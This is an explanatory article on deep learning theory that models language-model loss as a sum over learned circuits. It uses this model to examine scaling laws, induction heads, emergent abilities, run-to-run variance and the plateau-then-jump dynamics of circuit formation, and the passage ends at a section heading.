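# Neural network loss as a sum over learned circuits: what averaging can and cannot predict about scaling and emergence

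## Smooth loss curves and abrupt abilities

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts those values until the function's outputs fit a body of data, and the loss measures how badly they fit. One family of models in deep learning theory treats the loss as a sum over many circuits, which are separate mechanisms inside the network that it either has or has not learned. These models were developed to explain a contrast in how large language models improve. Their loss falls predictably enough as they grow that engineers can plan around it, but particular abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, appear suddenly at some size after smaller models have almost always failed.

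### What the loss measures

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are the units that text is split into, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each position in a training document, an optimisation procedure compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the network slightly to raise that token's probability.

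The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

- Probability 1/2 on the correct token: $-\log_2(1/2) = 1$ bit
- Probability 1/8 on the correct token: $-\log_2(1/8) = 3$ bits

The mean loss over these two tokens is 2 bits. Halving the probability of the correct token adds one bit to that token's loss, and a model that always put all its probability on the correct token would have a loss of zero. Papers on language models mostly use natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

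The figure that researchers plot is a mean over the data distribution, that is, over text of every kind in the proportions in which the data contain it:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{preceding text})\right]$$

Researchers estimate the loss $L$ on text that they kept out of training. A pattern that occurs in every second sentence has a large influence on $L$, while one that occurs once in a million tokens has almost none, however badly the model handles it.

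A network's parameters are its adjustable values. Each training step updates them once, using a batch of examples. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed produce different networks, usually with nearly the same loss.

### Scaling laws

How the loss depends on size became a quantitative subject for language models with Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Most of these models were transformers, the network design behind most language models since: a stack of layers in which components called attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Where neither data nor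 training time held the model back, the loss in nats followed

$$L(N) \approx \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \alpha_N \approx 0.076, \quad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, excluding the tables that turn tokens into numbers, and $N_c$ is a fitted constant with no deeper meaning. A rule of this form is called a power law. A power law fitted to measurements of how loss falls with parameters, data or training steps is called a scaling law. Taking logarithms of both sides gives $\log L = \alpha_N \log N_c - \alpha_N \log N$, so the curve is a straight line with slope $-\alpha_N$ when both axes are logarithmic.

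With an exponent of 0.076, doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95. By the same formula, a model with a million parameters has a loss of about 4.0 nats and a model with a billion has about 2.4. Halving the loss takes roughly nine thousand times as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found similar lines for the amount of data (exponent 0.095) and for computation (0.050), some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly, and losses differed by roughly 0.02 between seeds.

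Researchers concluded from these results that most of any extra computation should go to larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this advice led to GPT-3 and similar models. Hoffmann and colleagues revised the advice in 2022, but the regularity itself still held.

No such line can continue forever, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can push its loss below that unpredictability. The loss above this floor is called the reducible loss, and a theory of scaling has to explain it. No such theory existed in 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to thermodynamics, which relates the pressure and temperature of a gas without reference to its molecules. They hoped that someone would find the underlying "statistical mechanics". *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason for the power law as unclear. A sum over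 circuits is one candidate for the missing theory, with circuits in the place of molecules.

### A circuit that forms abruptly

The word "circuit" comes from research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of features, such as a curve detector, and the weighted connections between them. It describes a unit in an image classifier that detects cars by drawing on units that detect wheels and windows. The paper explicitly presents the claim that networks consist of circuits as speculation. It also reports that some neurons respond to several unrelated things (one fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs), which can make the boundary of a circuit hard to draw. Theories of the loss use the word a little more loosely, for any part of a network that carries out one computation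 or retrieves one piece of knowledge.

The best-studied circuit in language models is the induction head, which is actually a pair of attention heads in different layers. Suppose the name "Dursley" has appeared once in a text, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". At each token's position, the head in the earlier layer has copied in information about the token before it. When "D" appears again, the head in the later layer attends to the token that followed the earlier "D", which is "urs", and raises the probability that "urs" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, because it depends only on the repetition.

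Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked the formation of induction heads in 34 transformers during training. They measured how much a model gains from context by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. Early in training the gain was under 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats, and induction heads formed over the same period. The gain then stayed at about that level for the rest of training, and was much the same for models of very different sizes. This is an example of a phase change, a short stretch of training, or of scale, in which performance on one task moves from poor to good after a plateau.

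Olsson and colleagues also tested in two ways whether induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning. One-layer transformers, which cannot form induction heads, never showed the jump until a small change to the architecture let a single layer perform the same operation. And when the researchers disabled the induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all of the gain from context disappeared. The evidence for large models is weaker because it is correlational and in some cases comes from only 15 snapshots of a training run. The timing of the jump is at least partly predictable. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time until an induction head emerges in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

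The formation of induction heads is unusual because it shows up in the overall loss curve, as a bump. This is the only place in training where the curve steepens. Olsson and colleagues point out that this implies a large change, because the curve is an average over a great many tokens, and the onset of a skill like arithmetic "would be microscopic" on it. Text is full of repeated names and phrases, so a circuit for repetition improves predictions nearly everywhere. Some predictions still get worse. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" during this phase change but worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had preceded "Dursley".

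### An ability that smaller models lack

Arithmetic is the standard example of an ability that changes abruptly with model size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, tested models of different sizes on arithmetic problems, giving each a few solved examples in its input. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes the results for three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters answered correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was correct 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion parameters, was correct 80% of the time.

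*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases and named them emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger models have, with a steep rise in between. One example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at any size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be at fault. PaLM, a Google model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without the suggested changes. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have failed to predict this result, and the GPT-3 developers' suggested explanation was also wrong.

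The evidence that abilities improve *sharply* with model size is weaker than the evidence for the phase change in induction heads. Each point on these curves is a separate model, and there are few points. GPT-3's largest version has 13 times as many parameters as its second largest, with no measurement in between. Researchers also dispute whether some of the jumps are artefacts of how the tasks are scored (see "Predicting when a particular ability will appear").

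### The total as a sum of small phase changes

We can predict a large model's loss in advance, often to within a few hundredths of a nat, but not what the model will be able to do. Ganguli and colleagues, whose paper centres on this contrast, explain that any one task is a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the overall loss barely changes, much as a day's weather varies more than a seasonal average.

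Suppose, for illustration, that one token in a million is part of the answer to a three-digit sum, and that a new circuit cuts the loss on those tokens by 5 nats. The mean loss then falls by 0.000005 nats, which is too small to see on the curve and four thousand times smaller than the difference from changing the seed.

This explains how one jump can go unnoticed, but not why the whole curve is smooth. For that, something must also spread the jumps out over training. If a hundred thousand circuits of that size formed within the same short stretch, the mean loss would visibly drop by half a nat.

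*A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, August 2022) proposes a way that abrupt changes could produce a smooth loss curve. Its main subject is grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly. From their experiments, Nanda and Lieberum guessed more broadly that every circuit forms in its own phase change, and that a large model contains very many circuits, which form at different times because they differ in complexity and importance. The loss curve would then be the sum of many drops too small and scattered to make out individually. They added that scaling laws might follow from the statistics of how circuits are distributed.

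A small experiment shows how a model's total loss can combine several abrupt drops. Researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers and split its loss into six parts, one for each digit of the answer. Each part fell in its own phase change, and the total loss showed a series of small bumps. With fifteen-digit numbers, there were sixteen separate drops. The order in which the model learned the digits varied between runs. The researchers also counted induction heads and emergent abilities as evidence that loss curves combine many such drops.

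These results fell far short of establishing the claim for language models, and Nanda and Lieberum labeled it speculation. They were confident in their results on toy tasks but much less confident in extending them. A curve with six bumps is still visibly bumpy, and the argument for a smooth curve assumes thousands more. They also derived no exponent to compare with the 0.076 reported in 2020. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) later derived one, as described in "How circuit frequencies produce a power law".

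The conjecture is not yet an explanation. A sum of abrupt drops can be smooth or jagged, so we need to know under what conditions it is smooth. We also need to know why a neural network's loss follows a power law, the only kind of curve that is straight on logarithmic axes, when it could fall smoothly in many other ways. Finally, if the total does average over thousands of circuits, we need to know how much we can learn from it about when a single ability will arrive.

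## The loss as a sum of learned and unlearned circuits

How smooth a sum of abrupt drops is depends on how large they are and how often they come together. To make this precise, number the circuits $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and give each an indicator $X_k$, which is 1 if the network has learned circuit $k$ and 0 if it has not. The loss is then

$$L = L_\infty + \sum_k w_k\,(1 - X_k)$$

Here $L_\infty$ is the floor, which is the loss of a network that has learned every circuit. The sum is the reducible loss. The weight $w_k$ is how much learning circuit $k$ lowers the mean loss. It equals the circuit's use frequency $p_k$, the fraction of the data on which the circuit improves the prediction, times the average gain on those data. For the hypothetical three-digit-sum circuit, $p_k = 10^{-6}$ and the average gain is 5 nats, so $w_k = 5 \times 10^{-6}$ nats.

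Suppose the floor is 1.5 nats and there are only three circuits, with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 nats. A network that has learned none of them has a loss of 2.1 nats, and a network that has learned the first and third has a loss of 1.7 nats.

The formula assumes that a circuit lowers the loss by the same amount whatever else the network has learned. Michaud and colleagues start with the loss as some function of all the indicators. It becomes a sum once they assume that each prediction relies on at most one circuit. They call such examples monogenic, after traits like cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene. The sum also holds if several circuits help with the same prediction, as long as their reductions in loss add up.

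### What the learning probability refers to

A finished network either contains a circuit or lacks it, so the probability of learning a circuit must be defined over a wider set of cases. For the learning probability $q_k = P(X_k = 1)$, these cases share the same model size, kind and amount of data, and length of training. Which other factors can vary depends on the question.

The randomness most often comes from the seed. If researchers train the same model many times with different seeds, $q_k$ is the fraction of runs that learn circuit $k$. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia, a family of openly released language models, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do it, while all ten succeeded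 at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. The task is only a stand-in for a circuit, and ten runs give a rough estimate. If the true probability is 0.5, the fraction of successes has a standard deviation of 0.16.

Networks of different sizes cannot share their initial parameters, so each point on a curve of loss against model size comes from a different random initialization. Michaud and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why their curves were noisier across model sizes than across dataset sizes, where they used one seed throughout.

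The training data are also a sample, and a rare pattern may or may not be in it. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyses a learner for which this is the only source of chance. The learner stores every example it meets and makes an error only on a feature (a word, say) that it has never met. If feature $k$ turns up in any one example with probability $p_k$, then after $n$ examples

$$q_k = 1 - (1 - p_k)^n, \qquad \text{expected error} = \sum_k p_k\,(1 - p_k)^n$$

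This is the general formula with $w_k = p_k$ and a floor of zero. The learner is deterministic, so changing the seed would not affect it.

Someone forecasting a model's abilities before it is trained uses $q_k$ in yet another sense, as a degree of belief. This belief reflects uncertainty that repeating the training run would not resolve, such as whether a new architecture learns well at all. The spread between seeds can therefore be far smaller than the likely error of a forecast.

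### The mean and the variance

Whichever reading of $q_k$ applies, the mean loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = L_\infty + \sum_k w_k\,(1 - q_k)$$

This calculation does not assume that circuits are learned independently, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means even when the terms depend on one another. Suppose every circuit has $q_k = 0.5$ and the circuits are always learned together, so half of all runs learn every circuit and half learn none. The mean loss is midway between the losses of these two outcomes, the same as it would be for independent circuits, but no single run has a loss near the mean.

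Independence matters for how far a single run falls from the mean, and most large models are trained only once. The variance, which is the mean squared distance from the mean, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(L) = \sum_k w_k^2\, q_k(1 - q_k) + \sum_{j \neq k} w_j w_k\, \mathrm{Cov}(X_j, X_k)$$

The first sum comes from uncertainty about whether a run learns each circuit. The factor $q_k(1-q_k)$ reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $q_k = 0.5$ and is zero for a circuit that every run learns or every run misses. The covariance in the second sum is the probability that a run learns both circuits minus $q_j q_k$, the probability if they were independent. With ten thousand circuits, the first sum has ten thousand terms and the second has almost a hundred million, so even very small covariances can outweigh the first sum.

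Covariances can also be negative. They are negative in Hutter's model because each example contains only one feature, so the presence of one feature rules out the others. With 100 equally common features and 100 examples, the number of distinct features the learner has seen has a standard deviation of 3.1, compared with 4.8 if the features were independent. Hutter uses the negative covariances to show that one run is enough when data are plentiful, because the standard deviation of the learner's running average error becomes small compared with its mean for any distribution of features.

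### Ten thousand equal circuits

Let $K$ circuits have equal weights, the same learning probability $q$ and the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair. (The correlation is the covariance divided by $q(1-q)$, so that 1 means the two circuits always come together.) The fraction of circuits that a run learns then has variance

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{K}\,\bigl[1 + (K-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With $K = 10{,}000$, $q = 0.5$ and independent circuits, the fraction of circuits learned has variance $0.25/10{,}000$ and standard deviation 0.005. About 95% of runs learn between 49% and 51% of the circuits. If 1 nat of loss is divided equally among the circuits, the loss typically differs from its mean by about 0.005 nats.

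Now suppose each pair has a correlation of 0.01. This is hard to notice in any one pair, because the probability of learning both rises only from 0.25 to 0.2525. But the bracket becomes $1 + 9{,}999 \times 0.01$, or about 101, and the standard deviation rises to 0.050. The average of the ten thousand circuits now varies as much as the average of 99 independent ones. Adding more circuits hardly reduces the standard deviation, which cannot fall below $\sqrt{q(1-q)\rho}$, or 0.05 here.

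A forecaster's uncertainty about $q$ has the same effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks that $q$ is either 0.4 for every circuit or 0.6 for every circuit, with equal probability. Even if the circuits are independent once $q$ is known, the forecast for the fraction learned has a standard deviation of about 0.1 when there are many circuits, and adding more will not bring it below 0.1.

### Unequal weights

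Circuits that differ in weight average out less well than the same number of equal ones. The effective number of circuits measures by how much:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

When the weights are equal, $K_{\text{eff}}$ equals $K$. Survey statisticians use the same ratio for samples that weight some respondents more than others. If the circuits are independent and share one learning probability $q$, the standard deviation of the loss is the total weight times $\sqrt{q(1-q)/K_{\text{eff}}}$.

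A single heavy circuit can bring this number down drastically. Start again with 10,000 circuits and give one of them a larger share of the total weight, with the rest divided equally:

| Share of the heaviest circuit | Effective number of circuits |
|---|---|
| 0.01% (all equal) | 10,000 |
| 1% | about 5,050 |
| 10% | about 99 |
| 50% | about 4 |

In the last case, with $q = 0.5$, runs fall into two groups. Runs that learned the heavy circuit have about a quarter of the reducible loss left, and those that did not learn it have about three quarters left. The other 9,999 circuits average out almost perfectly, but this does not narrow the gap between the two groups.

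A circuit with a large weight adds little to the spread in the final loss if every run learns it. Induction heads are an example, because transformers with two or more layers form them reliably. The spread comes mostly from circuits on the frontier, the range that a given network is about to learn, where $q_k$ is not close to 0 or 1. A network may have learned a million circuits and still have a frontier of a few dozen, in which case its loss would average over only those few dozen.

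### What each assumption supports

| Assumption | Conclusion that rests on it | Consequence if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | The formula for the loss, and so the mean | The mean also depends on which circuits occur together |
| Learning is all-or-nothing | Abrupt gains on individual tasks | Individual gains become gradual |
| Dependence is weak | One run lies close to the mean | Runs scatter, however many circuits there are |
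| No circuit dominates the frontier | One run lies close to the mean, with no visible steps | A single circuit shows up in the total |

It is additivity that frees the mean from any need for independence. If a task requires two circuits at once, the loss contains the product $X_1X_2$, whose mean is the probability of learning both. That probability depends on their covariance. (Such tasks return in "Predicting when a particular ability will appear".)

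The total loss can be smooth even if circuits are not learned all-or-nothing. Suppose $X_k$ can take any value between 0 and 1, to allow for partly learned circuits, and let $q_k$ be its mean. The formula for the mean loss stays the same, and each circuit's variance is at most $q_k(1-q_k)$. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence that individual circuits are learned abruptly. That evidence has to come from the circuits themselves, as with the induction heads.

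The four assumptions together also do not imply a *gradual* decline. If ten thousand independent circuits all had their transition at the same model size, every run would have nearly the same loss, and that loss would drop sharply at that size. For a gradual decline, the learning probabilities must rise at different model sizes or at different times in training, as discussed in "How circuit frequencies produce a power law".

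### A test on image classifiers

Researchers have no complete list of a language model's circuits, so they cannot put measured values of $q_k$ into the variance formula. The closest test uses individual test examples in place of circuits. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. Jordan did 60,000 runs for each of several training lengths, varying only the seed among runs of the same length, and recorded which of the 10,000 test images each network got wrong.

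An error on an image is an indicator like $X_k$, and its probability can be estimated from the 60,000 runs. If errors on different images are independent, the networks' accuracy after 64 passes through the training data should have a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points. The measured value was 0.149. For one pair of difficult images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% the second. Independence implies that 21.97% would classify both correctly, and 21.83% did.

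After only 4 passes, the same calculation gives 0.22 points, but the measured spread was 0.56. An average correlation of well under 0.01 between images is enough to produce that gap. So for the same kind of network and the same data, the independence assumption can fail badly after short training and hold almost exactly after longer training. The assumption can also fail at the end of a run if training is unstable. Jordan retrained two versions of BERT, an older language model, 1,000 times each on a sentence-comparison task. The estimated spread in true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger.

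These results do not carry over directly to circuits, because one circuit may serve thousands of images, and the errors on those images would then rise and fall together. Errors become nearly independent after long training, which suggests that the remaining differences between runs each affect few images. Many small circuits on the frontier would produce such differences, but other mechanisms might too.

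Jordan also separates real differences between networks from chance differences due to a finite test set. The long runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation across runs would be 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images, less than a quarter of the standard deviation on the test set. A small validation set likewise makes the losses of different runs look more different than they are.

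### How much the loss of a language model varies

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest openly available set of repeated training runs for GPT-type language models. It adds nine runs to the existing one at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and includes their intermediate snapshots. Van der Wal and colleagues define stability as the standard deviation of a measurement across seeds and conclude that language modelling is "largely stable", though their analysis centres on test accuracy, internal representations and parameter statistics. Baherwani and colleagues studied models of the same sizes with the same number of seeds.

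Several smaller studies give figures for the loss itself. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) covers eight translation models, each with four seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the effect of the initial parameters from that of the data order. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) subtracts the estimated noise due to the finite validation set. The runs in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) differ in their text, which comes from three independently sampled pools.

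| Source | Model and data | What varied | Runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* | Eight translation models | Seed | 4 per model | 0.0021 to 0.0057, depending on the test set |
| *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 300 million parameters, 200 million tokens | Initial parameters and data order | 5 | 0.0082 |
| | | Initial parameters only | 5 | 0.0076 |
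| | | Data order only | 5 | 0.0072 |
| *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 50 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | Initial parameters and data order | 5 | 0.0027 |
| *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 1.5 billion parameters, 1 billion tokens, repeated | Sampled text | 3 per setting | 0.0002 to 0.0032 |

All of these values are below 0.01, compared with the difference of roughly 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020. In the runs on sampled text the loss was about 3, so the spread was at most about 0.1% of the loss. The rows differ in tokens, data and training, and do not show how the spread changes with model size.

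With five runs and normally distributed losses, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one, so the differences between the three rows for the 300-million-parameter model mean little. If initial parameters and data order made separate contributions, varying both should give a standard deviation of about 0.0105, but the measured value was 0.0082. The lower value fits earlier findings, which Jordan replicated for long training runs, that almost any small disturbance at the start grows until it produces nearly the full variation between runs, but five runs are too few to settle whether the contributions are separate.

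A small set of runs can also miss rare failures. Two of the fifty Pythia runs, both with 410 million parameters, had sudden spikes in the loss and drops in accuracy. At that rate, a set of five runs would contain no such failure about 80% of the time. Such a failure affects many abilities at once, so averaging over circuits cannot remove its effect.

Training the largest models several times with different seeds is usually too expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a cheaper measure of noise, the fluctuation between the last few snapshots of a single run. This may be adequate for comparing benchmarks, but it cannot replace the spread between seeds in a model that treats the loss as a sum over circuits. Neighbouring snapshots presumably share nearly all their circuits, whereas another seed could have produced a different set.

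### Why a small spread is weak evidence

A sum over many small, nearly independent circuits implies a small spread in the loss, so the measurements are compatible with it, but they are also compatible with much else. If the frontier of the 50-million-parameter model consists of independent circuits of equal weight, each with a learning probability of 0.5, the standard deviation of the loss is the frontier's total weight divided by $2\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of circuits in it. The measured spread of 0.0027 could then come from about 8,800 circuits with a total weight of half a nat, 88 circuits with a total weight of a twentieth of a nat, or a single circuit worth 0.005 nats. Choosing between these requires knowing the frontier's total weight, which cannot be determined from the spread alone.

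Models with no circuits can vary even less between runs. Jordan repeatedly trained a regularised linear model, which has a single best solution that every run approaches, and found a standard deviation in accuracy of less than 0.01 percentage points. A small spread may therefore simply mean that training reliably converges to similar solutions.

Runs with similar totals are more informative if their parts differ. In van der Wal and colleagues' runs, accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, settling at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Baherwani and colleagues found that individual abilities appear at different times in different runs, and sometimes not at all. Both results are what we would expect if the loss is a sum over circuits. The first is weaker evidence, since a tiny, gradual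 change can switch a model's answer when it is nearly undecided between two.

A direct test would be to record which circuits each of many training runs had learned, add up the weights of the circuits each run was missing, and compare that sum with the run's measured loss. This is feasible for artificial tasks, where the experimenter chooses the parts and how often each one occurs.

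## How one circuit is learned: abruptness and chance

The indicator $X_k$ is either 0 or 1, but training by gradient descent changes each parameter only slightly at each step, so every circuit must pass through partly learned states. The sum over learned and unlearned circuits is a good approximation if few circuits are in such a state at once. Whether that holds depends on how the parts of a circuit work together and on how much its development varies between runs.

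### Why a circuit can form slowly and then quickly

Some circuits would form without any plateau. Suppose a circuit consists of a single parameter $x$ whose ideal value is 1, and that it contributes $p(1-x)^2$ to the loss. Here $p$ is the circuit's use frequency, and $(1-x)^2$ is the error on the examples where the circuit is useful. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $x$ moves downhill at a rate equal to the slope of the loss:

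$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2p(1-x)$$

The distance from 1 shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time, so progress is fastest at the very start.

Many mechanisms in a transformer have several parts that help only in combination. In an attention head, for example, the query and key weight matrices determine which earlier positions the head attends to, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies from those positions and how that affects the prediction. A head that attends to the right position but copies nothing useful does not lower the loss. Changing what the head copies also hardly helps while it attends to random positions.

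Each part therefore receives only a weak training signal until the others begin to work. Once they do, an improvement in one part strengthens the signal to the rest, and learning speeds up until little error remains. The circuit's contribution to the loss follows an S-shaped curve, staying nearly flat at first, then falling steeply and levelling off.

### The simplest case

Let the circuit have two parts, $x$ and $y$, and let its effect be their product. Its contribution to the loss is

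$$L = p(1 - xy)^2$$

This equals $p$ when the circuit is missing and zero when it is complete. Gradient flow changes the two parts at the rates

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2py(1-xy), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = 2px(1-xy)$$

The rate for $x$ contains $y$ as a factor, and the rate for $y$ contains $x$. If both are close to zero, neither moves much. The product $u = xy$ measures how far the circuit has formed, and it changes at the rate

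$$\frac{du}{dt} = y\frac{dx}{dt} + x\frac{dy}{dt} = 2p\,(x^2 + y^2)(1-u)$$

The two rates also imply that $x^2 - y^2$ stays constant, so parts that start equal remain equal. In that case $x^2 + y^2 = 2u$, and

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 4pu(1-u)$$

Mathematicians call this the logistic equation. Dividing by $u(1-u)$ and integrating gives

$$\ln\frac{u}{1-u} = \ln\frac{u_0}{1-u_0} + 4pt$$

where $u_0$ is the starting value. If $x$ and $y$ both start at 0.01, then $u_0 = 0.0001$. The circuit is half formed when the left-hand side reaches zero, at $t = \ln(9999)/4p$, or about $2.3/p$. The rise from 10% to 90% takes $2\ln(9)/4p$, or about $1.1/p$.

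| Use frequency $p$ | Time until half formed | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | 110 |
| 0.001 | 2,300 | 1,100 |
| 0.0001 | 23,000 | 11,000 |

Time here is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Rarer circuits form later and their transitions take longer, but the ratio of end time to start time is the same for all circuits. A circuit reaches 10% at $1.75/p$ and 90% at $2.85/p$, a ratio of 1.63. The measured transition of induction heads was similar, with the number of training tokens roughly doubling from start to end.

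By this calculation, the rise takes almost half as long as the wait before it, so it is only moderately abrupt. A smaller starting value makes the rise more abrupt relative to the wait. With $u_0 = 10^{-8}$, the wait doubles to $4.6/p$ and the rise still takes $1.1/p$. Adding a third part has a larger effect. With three equal parts and the original starting product of 0.0001, the wait is about $10.3/p$ and the rise about $1.0/p$.

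These figures come from an equation that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived for linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights. In the notation used here, a circuit with $n$ equal parts grows at the rate $2pn\,u^{2-2/n}(1-u)$. Saxe and colleagues showed that, from suitable starting weights, such a network learns each independent pattern of correlation between inputs and outputs along its own S-shaped curve. Learning time is roughly inversely proportional to the strength of the correlation. In their simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely. So did a network with a nonlinear function between its layers, though they cautioned that this result probably depends on the task.

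*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) compares these networks with shallow ones, which have no hidden layer. Shallow networks approach the solution exponentially, as the single parameter did above, while deep ones improve very slowly for much of training and then rapidly.

The calculation leaves out a great deal, including interactions between circuits, and it uses squared error instead of cross-entropy. Developers also commonly train language models with Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each parameter's updates according to the size of recent gradients, so the learning time need not be proportional to $1/p$.

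### Removing the plateau

If plateaus arise because several parts must work together, supplying one part ready-made should shorten them. In the two-part example, a circuit that starts with $y$ close to 1 has almost no plateau, because $x$ receives a strong signal from the beginning.

Baherwani and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with small transformers. The network received 16 random input bits and had to produce 16 output bits. Each output bit was the parity of three input bits, which is whether the number of ones among them was odd or even. The network therefore had to find the right three positions for each output and then compute their parity.

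With ordinary training, the loss stayed flat for long periods between sudden drops, and each drop came when the network learned one of the output bits. In one drop that the researchers examined closely, two attention heads had jointly learned to attend to the correct positions for that bit. Runs with different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times.

The researchers then added a bias to the attention scores that favoured the correct positions, and the network learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a harder version, where each output depended on eight of the 16 bits, a network without the bias made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, while one with it learned the task in under 1,000. This is good evidence that the search for an attention pattern caused the plateau, at least in this task. The result may not extend to induction heads, however, because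 the correct pattern here was the same for every input, and an induction head needs a pattern that changes with the text.

### Progress during the plateau

A network can be learning while its loss curve is nearly flat. In the two-part example, $x$ and $y$ grow from 0.01 to 0.1 by $t = 1.15/p$, which is half the time the circuit takes to become half formed. By then the loss has fallen by only 2%, but $\ln(u/(1-u))$ has risen at a constant rate since the first step. A researcher who could measure it would see steady progress and no sign of an approaching jump.

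*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) showed this effect for sparse parity, in which a network receives a string of bits and must output the parity of a few of them without being told which. During the plateau, training gradually strengthened the weights on the relevant bits, but this did not show in the loss. Training was not a random search, even though knowing only some of the relevant bits does not help predict the answer. A random search would have succeeded very early in a few runs out of a great many, and no run did so in a million trials. The time of success also depended much more on the initial parameters than on which examples the network saw. For a simplified network, the paper includes a proof that the plateau takes up most of the training time.

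While that experiment tracked a network's weights, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, looked for recognisable intermediate results inside the network. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and graph searches. On six of them, the loss fell slowly and then quickly as they increased training compute. Similar transitions appeared within single training runs.

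On some of these tasks, Naidu and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions that predict a given quantity from the network's internal activity. In binary addition, one such quantity was the carry bit, the 1 carried over from the previous column. The probes could detect carry bits for the early digits before the loss dropped, and they did better than the same probes on a network with random weights. The researchers call these intermediate results "quiet features". They propose that computing some of the carries does not prevent errors in the answer, so the loss hardly improves until the network learns the rest of the computation.

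A probe can detect information that a network does not use, so the researchers also removed the direction in the network's activity that carried each feature.

| Task and feature | Loss before removal | Loss after removal | After removing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition, carry | $7.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.031 | $7.8 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 16-bit addition, next bit of first number | $7.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | $8.5 \times 10^{-10}$ |
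| 32-bit addition, next bit of first number | $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.79 | $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Breadth-first graph search, list of points still to visit | 0.0011 | 0.128 | 0.0046 |

Most of the features clearly matter, though the second row is an exception. The networks' low losses before removal imply that they had already learned their tasks. The removals therefore show what a finished network relies on, but don't directly show that the early version of a feature helped build the later circuit. Many quiet features also became harder to read with the probes after the transition, possibly because the network had begun representing the same information in another way.

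### What all-or-nothing can mean

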